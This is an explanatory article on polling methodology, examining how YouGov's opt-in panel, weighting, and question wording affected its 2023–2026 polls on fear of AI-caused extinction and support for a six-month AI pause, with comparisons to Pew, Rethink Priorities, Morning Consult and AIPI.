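# How question wording and an opt-in panel shaped YouGov's polls on AI extinction and an AI pause

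## How YouGov turns a volunteer panel into a national percentage

On 3 April 2023 the online polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% answered "very" or "somewhat". In the same poll, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, as proposed in an open letter that more than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed.

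Both numbers are estimates for every adult in the country, based on interviews with members of YouGov's opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who signed up to take surveys. The traditional alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, usually because the pollster draws telephone numbers or home addresses at random. YouGov instead chooses which volunteers to interview, then counts some of their answers more heavily than others.

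### From sign-up to percentage

Any adult living in the United States can join YouGov's panel. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and pays them in points. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reported that a short survey earns 500 to 1,000 points and a $15 gift card costs 25,000. That works out to 30 to 60 cents a survey. The resulting panel does not match the country's demographics. For example, according to HuffPost's *Methodology* for its joint polls with YouGov, a 32-year-old white woman with a college degree is more likely to join than a 64-year-old Latino man with a high school degree.

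New members report their age, gender, race, education and voting behaviour, and YouGov uses these details to decide whom to invite. YouGov's co-founder and chief executive explains in *Reality Report* (Shakespeare, 2026) that a member who clicks an invitation goes to whichever survey most needs a person of that description at that moment. Members do not pick surveys by topic, which is a safeguard for polls on AI because people with strong feelings about it cannot seek them out.

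The next step is sample matching. In a technical note on its sampling, YouGov describes drawing a random target sample from the American Community Survey, a very large household survey by the US Census Bureau. YouGov has no contact details for the people in that target sample and never interviews them. Their records show what a random sample of the country would look like. For each record, YouGov then searches its panel for the most similar person available. Similarity is a number:

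D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d measures how far apart a volunteer and a person in the target sample are on one characteristic, such as age, and each w sets how much that characteristic counts. The volunteer with the smallest D stands in for that person.

YouGov can interview more people than it needs and keep the best matches. For an October 2025 survey, it interviewed 1,165 people and matched them down to 1,000, according to UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *UMass Lowell / YouGov Survey of U.S. Likely General Election Voters* (2025). When YouGov asked about AI and extinction again on 7–11 April 2023, it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens and balanced the target sample by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration.

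Weighting corrects some of the differences that matching leaves between the sample and the population. If half the population has a college degree but only 40% of the sample does, each graduate counts as 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 people and each non-graduate as 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. YouGov weights on many characteristics at once. In the April 2023 follow-up, it used gender, age, race, education, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, party identification, and voter registration. For party identification, it used each member's latest answer from before 15 March 2022, which the new questionnaire could not have influenced.

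YouGov (2026) used much the same list when it repeated the extinction question between 31 March and 2 April 2026, adding region and the 2024 presidential vote. The weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 98 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

YouGov adjusted the poll of 20,810 people less thoroughly than the follow-up poll, which had a twentieth as many respondents but a more careful design. The larger poll was part of YouGov's Daily Questions, which put three or four topical questions to a large sample of panellists on most weekdays. Anyone can also answer on the website or app and watch a live tally, but YouGov's final results count only people who were asked the questions during a regular survey. YouGov then weights those results by age, gender, race, education and political party. That list doesn't include past vote, turnout or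 registration, and YouGov mentions sample matching in its description of its tracking polls but not in its description of the Daily Questions.

### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range of chance variation from sampling. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving some answer. The margin is largest when p is one half. In that case, the formula gives ±3.0 points for the 1,099 respondents in the spring 2026 poll, while YouGov published ±3.8.

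The difference comes from the weights. When some people count for five and others for a twentieth, the result depends on fewer people than the headcount suggests. If the weights average one and have standard deviation s, the sample loses precision by a factor of 1 + s², which statisticians call the design effect. YouGov gave s as 0.809:

- design effect: 1 + 0.809² = 1.65
- effective sample: 1,099 / 1.654 ≈ 664
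- margin of error: 1.96 × √(0.25/664) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

YouGov gave a margin of error of "approximately 3%" for the April 2023 follow-up, which is what 1,000 respondents would yield without weighting. With weights as uneven as those used in 2026, the margin would have been 4.0%.

For 20,810 respondents, the unweighted formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points, and the 2026 weights would raise that to 0.9. Chance can hardly have moved the 46% or the 69%, but a bias shared by the whole panel stays the same size however many members answer. Suppose panel members are more worried about AI than similar people outside the panel, enough to raise a poll's figure by five points. A poll with the 2026 survey's margin of error would then typically miss the true figure by 5.4 points (the root-mean-square error). A poll with nineteen times as many interviews and a margin of 0.7 points would still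 miss it by 5.0.

YouGov's *Methodology* acknowledges that the margin of error describes only sampling variability and leaves out errors from question wording, differences in who takes surveys, and untruthful answers.

### People who never join

The whole procedure depends on the assumption that panel members and non-members who are identical on every matching variable would, on average, give the same answers. YouGov's technical note calls this ignorability. The two groups may differ in other ways, as long as those differences are unrelated to the questions. YouGov considers ignorability "in most cases, a plausible assumption", given how much it knows about its members.

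This approach is somewhat less dependable for questions about AI. According to the same note, YouGov could never match on computer use, because the panel contains nobody without experience of computers. Familiarity with technology probably influences opinions about AI. In the April 2023 follow-up, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never did. YouGov does not weight by AI use. If the sample had ten points too many frequent users in place of people who never used the tools, the national figure would be 2.6 points too high. That error is modest, but it is several times the larger poll's 0.7-point margin of sampling error.

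Researchers can check election polls against the vote count, and estimates of how many people smoke or draw benefits against government surveys. There is no official statistic on how many Americans fear extinction by AI, so the closest available check on YouGov's figure is to ask a probability sample the same question, word for word, though that sample has errors of its own.

### Tests of opt-in samples

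On subjects where official figures exist, opt-in samples have mostly been less accurate than random ones. In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center, a US research organisation that polls through its own randomly recruited panel, gave the same questionnaire to six online samples totalling 29,937 adults. Three samples came from probability-based panels and three from opt-in suppliers. Pew compared the answers with 28 benchmarks on topics such as voting, health and work. It reported in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* that the average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability-based ones. Among adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

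Pew's test is an imperfect guide to YouGov. Pew masked the suppliers' names, and it used simple quotas and its own weighting for the opt-in samples, so the test did not cover sample matching. The three probability panels were also inaccurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point.

Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", people who make little effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, a combination that would be true of almost no one. In the probability panels, between 1% and 2% did. Weighting does not correct this error because, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out, the standard adjustments for volunteer samples assume accurate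 answers. A false answer therefore counts as much as a true one from someone who reports the same age and education.

YouGov had a conspicuous failure of this sort in December 2023, when 20% of adults under 30 in a poll it ran with *The Economist* agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The finding made international news. In January 2024, Pew put the same question, word for word, to 5,140 adults from its own panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reported that 3% of under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The gap was wider on abortion, which 48% of young adults in the YouGov poll wanted always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, against 23% in Pew's. Pew also criticised the agree/disagree format because it invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. But both polls used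 that format, so the format alone cannot explain the difference.

Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, accepted much of the criticism. He told Undark that YouGov's own review showed staff had relaxed the quality standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should have been excluded. YouGov has since tightened its rules.

Cheap AI has added a new way to fake answers. Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew Research Center's work on methods, calculated in the center's May 2026 *Q&A* on bogus respondents that someone running five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Pew's panelists take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a cheat there would earn less than about $22 a month. The $30,000 figure fits open survey marketplaces better than it fits YouGov, which decides whom to invite and how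 often, but a cheat could run more than five accounts.

Measurements of bogus survey answers lag behind AI models. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults that Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. Four of its questions were traps, and 18% of respondents fell for at least one. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Only about 1% of the written answers looked machine-made. Pew identified these by phrases such as "As an AI" and an oddly formal style, and Mercer acknowledges that it may have missed subtler cases. A current model would probably avoid both giveaways and would be unlikely to say it had visited the space station.

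Mercer adds that checks for speeding and repeating one answer miss most bogus respondents. Dropping everyone who fell for a trap question worked better, and cut the share who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions from 7% to 1%. Machine-written answers are a small worry for the April 2023 polls, since ChatGPT was then only a few months old, but a larger one for the 2026 repeats.

### YouGov's defence and its record

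YouGov checks for more than speed. Shakespeare describes a score built from over 600 indicators, including the stability of a member's device and location, contradictions between surveys and the quality of written answers. In higher-risk cases, YouGov also runs software that looks for AI-generated text. In November 2025, YouGov ran its own benchmarking exercise covering 12 panel providers and put its fraud rate at 0.6% and the industry's at up to 16%.

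Such systems help only if staff switch them on. In March 2026, two months after Shakespeare's report, YouGov admitted that a 2024 survey on churchgoing in England and Wales contained potentially fraudulent responses. The survey was the basis for a widely publicised "quiet revival" of Christianity among the young. It had 13,146 respondents, as CNN's Christopher Lamb reported, which put its chance error below one point. The controls that catch people outside the country, repeat entrants and careless respondents were off because of human error, according to Tola Mbakwe of Premier Christian News. The Bible Society, which commissioned the survey, asked for and received assurances over 15 months, by its own account in Anglican Ink's *Bible Society withdraws its Quiet Revival report* (2026). It could not check for itself because it had no access to the detection systems, and readers of a published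 AI poll have no access either.

The best evidence for YouGov is its election record. The company correctly projected 92% of seats in the 2024 UK general election, and the political scientist John Sides, who uses its data, ranks it among the better opt-in pollsters. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024), Sides argues that one bad result for a small subgroup does not discredit every opt-in poll. He also notes that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential race. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, concluded in 2013 that volunteer samples had often done well in elections but that the evidence on other subjects was less clear.

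YouGov's AI results call for caution because the company weights by past vote, which predicts people's next vote very well but their views on AI poorly. In the spring 2026 poll, 52% of Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters were concerned about extinction, so getting the balance of voters right barely changes the result.

Rivers replies that probability samples are no longer very random either. A good response rate is now around 2%, and he argues that selecting people at random does little if nearly everyone then refuses. Pew does better by sending letters, but in one recent recruitment round it still wrote to 13,500 addresses to gain 933 new panellists. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) likewise argues that a random sample no longer guarantees accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of survey. Kennedy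 still defends random selection, but says its main value today is that it keeps fraudsters out.

Fraud would have to be very common to change the two AI figures much. Suppose a share b of respondents gives the positive answer to every question, and a share t of the sincere respondents holds the opinion. The poll's result will be b + (1 − b)t. If b is 18%, the share that Mercer's traps caught, a true 3% becomes 20%, which is the size of the Holocaust error. The same b would turn a true 62% into 69% and a true 34% into 46%.

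YouGov's follow-up poll suggests a lower value of b. Only 10% of its respondents were concerned about all nine causes of extinction on a list that included alien invasion, so at most about a tenth could have been saying yes to everything. If the share was the same in the first poll, at least 40% of sincere respondents were concerned and at least 66% supported the pause. Random clicking would distort the results less. Because two of the five options on each question are positive, it pulls results towards 40%, so if anything it would have lowered both reported figures.

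This fits Kennedy's view that opt-in and probability polls can give similar results for adults as a whole, but that problems arise with rare beliefs and young adults. That makes the age breakdowns the weakest part of the AI polls. In the April 2023 follow-up, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those over 64, but bogus respondents most often claim to be under 30.

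## April 2023: two polls and three wordings of the pause question

The letter in YouGov's pause question came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter was in the news by 29 March, when *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on its best-known supporters. YouGov ran its first poll five days later.

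The proposed pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter specified that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

### The poll of 3 April

YouGov asked 20,810 respondents three questions and published the results the same day. The first was how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), AI Impacts' running list of such polls, reports that 57% thought this likely, 23% thought it unlikely and 6% said AI was already more intelligent.

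YouGov next told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a halt to "certain large-scale AI systems", and quoted the phrase about profound risks. It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Among respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it and 18% were not sure.

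YouGov (2023) asked last how concerned people were, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very, 17% not at all, and 13% were not sure.

Neither question used the agree/disagree format that Pew criticised in the Holocaust poll, which leaves less room for acquiescence. Respondents chose between supporting and opposing, or picked a level of concern, including none, and anyone without a view could say so. The order of the options may still have mattered a little. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that people who fill in a survey themselves tend to pick options near the top of the list, and that Pew reverses the order of some scales for half its sample. YouGov's published results start with "strongly support" and "very concerned". If respondents saw the options in that order, it may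 have slightly raised both headline figures.

The poll had no knowledge filter, a question that checks whether people have heard of an issue before asking their opinion on it. YouGov did not ask whether respondents knew of the letter, which had been in the news for less than a week. It did not say who would enforce a pause or which "kinds of AI development" it meant, so a supporter could have been thinking of chatbots or facial recognition. It also did not ask respondents for their reasons or how firmly they held their views. The "not sure" option served as a partial filter, but people can pick "somewhat support" without having thought about a subject before.

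### The objections

Critics quickly noticed that YouGov had told respondents about 1,000 supporters of the pause and their fears, but not about any of its opponents. Castro's *The Sky Is Not Falling* had called the letter's fears "out-of-control" and warned that a pause would give China an advantage. By 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* had reported that four experts whose work the letter cited were unhappy with the letter.

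The other complaint was that people read about "profound risks to society and humanity" immediately before YouGov asked whether AI might end the human race. Earlier questions can substantially change how people answer later ones, which pollsters call an order effect. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of people who had just rated President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

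Some people doubted that the extinction question was worth asking. On 10 April, in *The Politics Of AI*, an episode of the FiveThirtyEight politics podcast, Druke (2023) discussed whether asking it was a good or bad use of polling.

### YouGov's second poll

YouGov redesigned the questionnaire for its follow-up poll of 7–11 April. YouGov wrote that it had taken up feedback from social media and the press. It wanted to avoid forcing people to accept that AI could end humanity, and to avoid frightening them with the letter first. It made these changes:

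- The poll opened with extinction in general. YouGov asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- AI then appeared as one of nine possible causes. YouGov drew up the list partly from an earlier poll in which people had named causes in their own words.
- Respondents first rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and "impossible" was one of the answers. Anyone who chose it skipped the question about concern.
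- The question about AI overtaking human intelligence was gone, and the pause question came after the extinction questions.
- The sample represented adult citizens, whereas the first poll had covered all adults.

Concern about AI stayed at 46%, with 18% of respondents very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Another 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity. YouGov included them in the total, although they did not see the concern question. Among respondents who did see it, 51% (46/0.90) were concerned.

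By AI Impacts' count, though, the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, which leaves about 7% undecided, down from 13%. The screen may have made it easier for some unsure people to say no.

The second poll is good evidence that the letter did not create most of the concern in the first, but weaker evidence that the letter had no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once. Leaving out the letter may have lowered concern while a run of questions about human extinction raised it by a similar amount. Also, with 1,000 people in the second poll, a true difference of three points would usually have been too small to distinguish from chance.

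### AI among nine causes

Nuclear weapons and world war worried the most people, at 66% each, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). AI came fifth with 46%, ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). When YouGov asked how likely each was to wipe out humanity, AI dropped to seventh, with 44% saying it was at least somewhat likely.

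These figures help clarify what respondents meant by "concerned". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own version of the poll later in April, pointed out that people might be reporting how probable they thought the event was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. All nine causes lead to the same outcome, human extinction, so if people had rated only how bad it would be, the nine figures would have been about equal. They ranged from 25% to 66%. Probability doesn't fully explain the answers either, since 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two percentages were nearly equal.

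In the opening questions, before YouGov had named any cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. More people, 46%, said they were concerned about AI causing it, although anyone with that concern should also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader event that includes it.

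The same poll contains much stronger evidence for that conclusion than a three-point gap, which would be weak support on its own. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. Since 43% had expressed concern about extinction in general, at least 40% of the sample were concerned about a named cause without having reported concern about extinction itself. A later YouGov survey fits this pattern. In it, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and that category includes both AI and nuclear weapons.

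"Fallacy" may be too harsh a word. A person who has never thought about extinction can answer the general question with little concern, then see "nuclear weapons" and remember a good reason to worry. Pew Research Center found something similar after the 2008 election, when 58% of voters picked the economy as their main issue from a list but only 35% named it unprompted. Whether or not it is a fallacy, the 46% measures how people respond once a pollster has suggested the danger, not how many already had it in mind.

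### Three versions of the pause question

To check whether its original wording had pushed people towards the pause, YouGov ran a split-sample test, randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of the question. One group saw only the final sentence, without the letter or any arguments. A second saw the original wording, and a third saw the original plus a reply from critics, who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society". The quotation is from a statement by Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank according to ITIF's *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023).

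| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April, original wording | 69% | 13% | 56 |
| 7–11 April, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 35 |
| 7–11 April, original wording | 61% | 19% | 42 |
| 7–11 April, both sides' arguments | 60% | 20% | 40 |

(Some later accounts, including AI Impacts', give 58% and 23% for the version without arguments, probably because of rounding.)

YouGov concluded that question wording "seems to have little effect here". The design was right for the purpose. Whatever is unusual about people who join survey panels should be equally common in all three groups, so a difference between the groups would come from either the wording or chance. The trouble is the size of the groups. A thousand people split three ways gives about 333 per version. The smallest difference that counts as statistically significant between two groups of n people is roughly

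1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the level of support. With p = 0.6 and n = 333, that comes to 7.4 points. Weighting raises it, as Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator for such tests, allows for. A similar poll of 1,000 citizens later that month, YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), had a published margin of error of 3.4 points where the unweighted formula gives 3.1. Scaling up by the same ratio puts the threshold at about 8.2 points.

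The largest difference YouGov found was four points, between 57% and 61%. With the 8.2-point threshold as the margin of error, mentioning the letter could have lowered support by as much as four points or raised it by as much as 12. Even without the loss from weighting, a test of this size would detect a real four-point effect only about 18% of the time, and the effect would have to be nearly 11 points to be detected 80% of the time. YouGov had polled 20,810 people a week earlier. If it had split them between the three versions, differences of about two points would have been visible.

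So the test rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. It also shows that the majority for a pause did not depend on mentioning the letter. The version without arguments still produced a 35-point lead, far more than chance could explain.

The two-sided version was also a mild test of how opposing arguments affect support. It cited more than 1,000 technology leaders in favour of a pause and unnamed "critics" against it, and left out Castro's more pointed claims about China and about delays to better healthcare. Mentioning a specific harm can change responses a great deal. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found 68% in favour of military action in Iraq, but 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. YouGov did not ask an equivalent question about AI, such as whether people would support a pause that let another country take the lead.

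### The fall from 69% to 61%

Both polls asked the question in its original wording, but support was eight points lower in the second, and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. Asking the same question in a different poll made twice as much difference as the biggest change in wording. The drop in support is unlikely to be due to chance, because the threshold for statistical significance is 5.3 points, or about 6.8 if the weights were as uneven as those YouGov used in 2026.

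YouGov noted that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out. Enthusiasm may have faded as people heard opposing arguments, though the second poll began only four days after the first, and prominent criticism had appeared before either. When YouGov repeated the version without arguments in June, AI Impacts recorded 56% support, almost the same as April's 57%, so if time explains the drop, nearly all of it happened within about a week.

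Question order is at least as plausible an explanation. In the first poll, respondents reached the pause question after being asked about machines more intelligent than people, and in the second, after being asked about nine ways humanity could end. The extinction questions could have increased support for a pause, or reduced it if AI looked less urgent next to nuclear war. Pew Research Center has found order effects in both directions, some larger than eight points. In a 2008 poll, 81% wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama when Pew had first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, compared with 66% when it had not.

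The switch from adults to citizens explains little of the difference in support. Even if non-citizens made up a tenth of the first sample and all of them supported the pause, 61% support among citizens would put the total at only 65%.

The remaining possible explanation is how YouGov drew and weighted the samples. Everyone in the first poll answered within a single day, and YouGov weighted that poll less thoroughly than the second. If the first sample had contained more people who were uneasy about AI, concern about extinction should also have been higher, but it was the same in both polls. However, YouGov had also changed the lead-in to the extinction question, which could have hidden a difference between the samples.

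The published results cannot separate the effects of timing, question order and sampling. Randomising the question order within one poll would have isolated the effect of order. The 69% figure is the highest of four results obtained within nine days. The 57% to 61% from the more carefully conducted poll is a better estimate of support for a pause that April.

### Young and old

Both polls found an age gap in concern about AI. If each age group had about 200 respondents, chance alone could explain a gap of only nine or ten points, far less than the 30 points between adults under 30 (60% concerned) and those aged 65 and over (30%).

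Little of this gap is specific to AI. Young adults were more worried than the oldest group about extinction in general (62% to 29%), and more of them thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years (30% to 13%). YouGov found age gaps about as large as AI's for climate change, asteroids, acts of God, infertility and alien invasion, but none for nuclear weapons or world war.

Some of the gap may come from the panel. Pew found that bogus respondents often claim to be young, so some of the 60% of under-30s who said they were concerned may have answered insincerely. This is an inference, because YouGov's report on the poll doesn't include a measure of such answers by age. If a fifth of the under-30s gave the positive answer to every question, roughly the level that would explain the Holocaust result, then 50% of the sincere ones were concerned, and the gap with the oldest group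 shrinks from 30 points to 20. The gap would disappear if 43% of the under-30s answered that way.

This explanation could hold even though there was no age gap on nuclear weapons. People who say yes to everything would inflate that figure too, but if 66% of sincere respondents are already concerned, the same fifth would add only seven points, too few to detect in groups of 200. They would add much more to concern about alien invasion, which few sincere respondents share.

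## The rest of 2023: the same questions asked in other words

Answering "very concerned" to YouGov's extinction question could mean that a person thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible or worried about it a lot. People also tend to answer the question they think the pollster has in mind, so some may have chosen "very concerned" just to say that human extinction would be bad.

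Rethink Priorities, which had pointed out this ambiguity, ran its own poll in April 2023 with separate questions about worry and likelihood. It recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and analysed the answers of the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks.

These were volunteers, like YouGov's panel, but Rethink Priorities adjusted the results differently. It used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. For each type of person i, the model predicted the share pᵢ who would give a certain answer. Rethink Priorities then averaged the predictions according to the number Nᵢ of such people in the country:

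national estimate = Σ Nᵢpᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

This method, multilevel regression and poststratification, can estimate the opinions of a type of person who is rare in the sample, because the model also uses the answers of similar people. Like YouGov's weighting, it cannot correct for differences between volunteers and other people of the same type.

### Worry and likelihood

Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or society. By its estimate, 72% worried only a little or not at all, and 28% worried a fair amount or more. The question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so it should have drawn more worry than a question about extinction alone. Yet the 28% is well below the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. Many of that 46% therefore seem to have expressed concern because a pollster raised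 the subject, not because they worry about it from day to day. However, few people may worry daily about nuclear war either, and Rethink Priorities did not ask about other issues for comparison.

YouGov had asked how likely AI was to end humanity without setting a time limit, and 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities set time limits, and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The same people answered both of its questions on the same scale, so the rise from 9% to 22% shows how much the time limit affected their answers.

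The remaining gap between 22% and 44% has two possible explanations. Some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. The answer options also differed. A person who saw a small but real danger could choose "only slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll, which did not count towards the 22%, but might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's, which counted towards the 44%.

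Rethink Priorities also considered whether people were hiding their views, perhaps for fear of seeming unhinged. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said so themselves, so there was little sign that many people were hiding their views.

AI got its lowest score when people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. This does not contradict YouGov's 44%, since the question did not record second choices. If everyone had ranked nuclear war first and AI second, AI would have scored zero.

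Asking for a number made the answers less consistent. In early June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered zero. In March, the polling firm Public First had offered six options for the chance of extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%.

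AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's real estimates must be far below 15%, because they consider several other dangers more serious than AI. Suppose someone gives AI a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100 and thinks four other causes are at least as likely. If the five are independent, the chance of surviving them all is at most 0.85⁵, or 44%, so that person would have to believe humanity will probably die out this century.

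### The pause question with a middle option

Rethink Priorities also rewrote YouGov's pause question and estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. In YouGov's poll earlier that month, which presented both sides' arguments, 60% were in favour and, by Rethink Priorities' count, 21% were against.

Three changes to the question could have lowered support:

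- Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the pause letter, where YouGov had written "more than 1,000". A large number suggests that informed people favour a pause, and perhaps that the pollster expects respondents to agree.
- It attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", which gave opponents the same standing as supporters. YouGov had called them "critics".
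- It offered a neutral answer, which gave people with only a slight leaning an alternative to "somewhat support".

The neutral option probably explains only part of the difference. In YouGov's two-sided version, about 19% were not sure. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 24% answered "neutral" or "don't know", about five points more, but opposition was also four points higher. A middle option should draw people away from both sides, so it cannot explain the higher opposition on its own.

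The sample may also have lowered support for a pause. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% more harm than good, while a telephone poll by Monmouth University in January had found 9% and 41%. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves might have made people more pessimistic. But Prolific's members, who earn money online, may also like AI more than similar people elsewhere do, and respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

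However, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with Monmouth's 55% on a very similar question, so its sample was not simply more relaxed about AI. To separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the wording, Rethink Priorities would have had to ask half its respondents YouGov's question.

During the week of YouGov's first poll, a third pollster had also asked about a pause. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), conducted online among 2,203 adults on 3–6 April, found 56% in favour of "a pause on the development of advanced AI", with 21% opposed and 23% without an opinion. Earlier in the questionnaire, respondents had read that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were among those calling for a pause. Because this poll began the day YouGov found 69% support, the 69% is less likely to have reflected a brief burst of enthusiasm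 after the letter came out.

### The AI Policy Institute's 76%

In July 2023, the newly founded AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group as well as a research organisation, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. In its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

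According to the release, 76% of voters thought that AI "could eventually pose a threat" to humanity's survival. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated the claim in almost the same words. But the detailed results, as AI Impacts lists them, are levels of concern about such a threat, and the 76% equals the share who expressed any concern at all. Next to YouGov's first poll, the reason for the high figure becomes clear:

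| Level of concern | YouGov, 3 April | AIPI, 18–21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | not offered | 24% |
| Very | 19% | 19% |
| Somewhat | 27% | 33% |
| Not very | 23% | apparently not offered |
| Not at all | 17% | 18% |
| Not sure or no answer | 13% | about 6% |
| **Reported as concerned** | **46%** | **76%** |

The share who were "not at all" concerned was almost the same in both polls. YouGov's scale had two levels of concern and two of unconcern, while AIPI's seems to have had three of concern and one of unconcern. Someone slightly worried could tell YouGov they were "not very concerned", but in AIPI's poll the mildest answer short of "not at all" was "somewhat concerned". If YouGov had counted everyone as concerned except those who were unsure or "not at all" concerned, its figure would have been 69%, so most of the 30-point gap comes from the scale.

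Monmouth's January poll supports this explanation. Monmouth asked people how worried they were about AI as a threat to human existence, and 55% said they were worried, while 44% said they were not.

The release also made the claim sound stronger by turning concern into belief. Even as a question about belief, "could eventually pose a threat" would be easy to agree with. "Could" only requires the outcome to be possible, "eventually" removes any time limit, and something can pose a threat to humanity without ever ending it. Anyone who gives extinction a 1% chance can agree. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, 87% of people gave a chance above zero, but that doesn't mean they all expected AI to kill everyone. YouGov's concern question describes a more definite event, since it is about the possibility that AI "will cause the end" of humanity.

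Other figures in the release need similar care. AIPI contrasted 72% who wanted to slow AI down with 8% who wanted to speed it up, but those numbers appear to come from different questions. AI Impacts lists one question that split 72% to 12% and another that split 82% to 8%. The release also gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. AIPI's later *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is more fully documented, with the complete wording of every question.

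### Agreeing with a statement

AIPI's poll also found that 70% of voters agreed, and 11% disagreed, with a statement published in May by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and signed by leading figures in the AI industry. The statement was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Acquiescence is a risk here because the statement gives only one side, and agreeing is polite and takes little thought. In one Pew Research Center experiment, 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose that view when the alternative was diplomacy.

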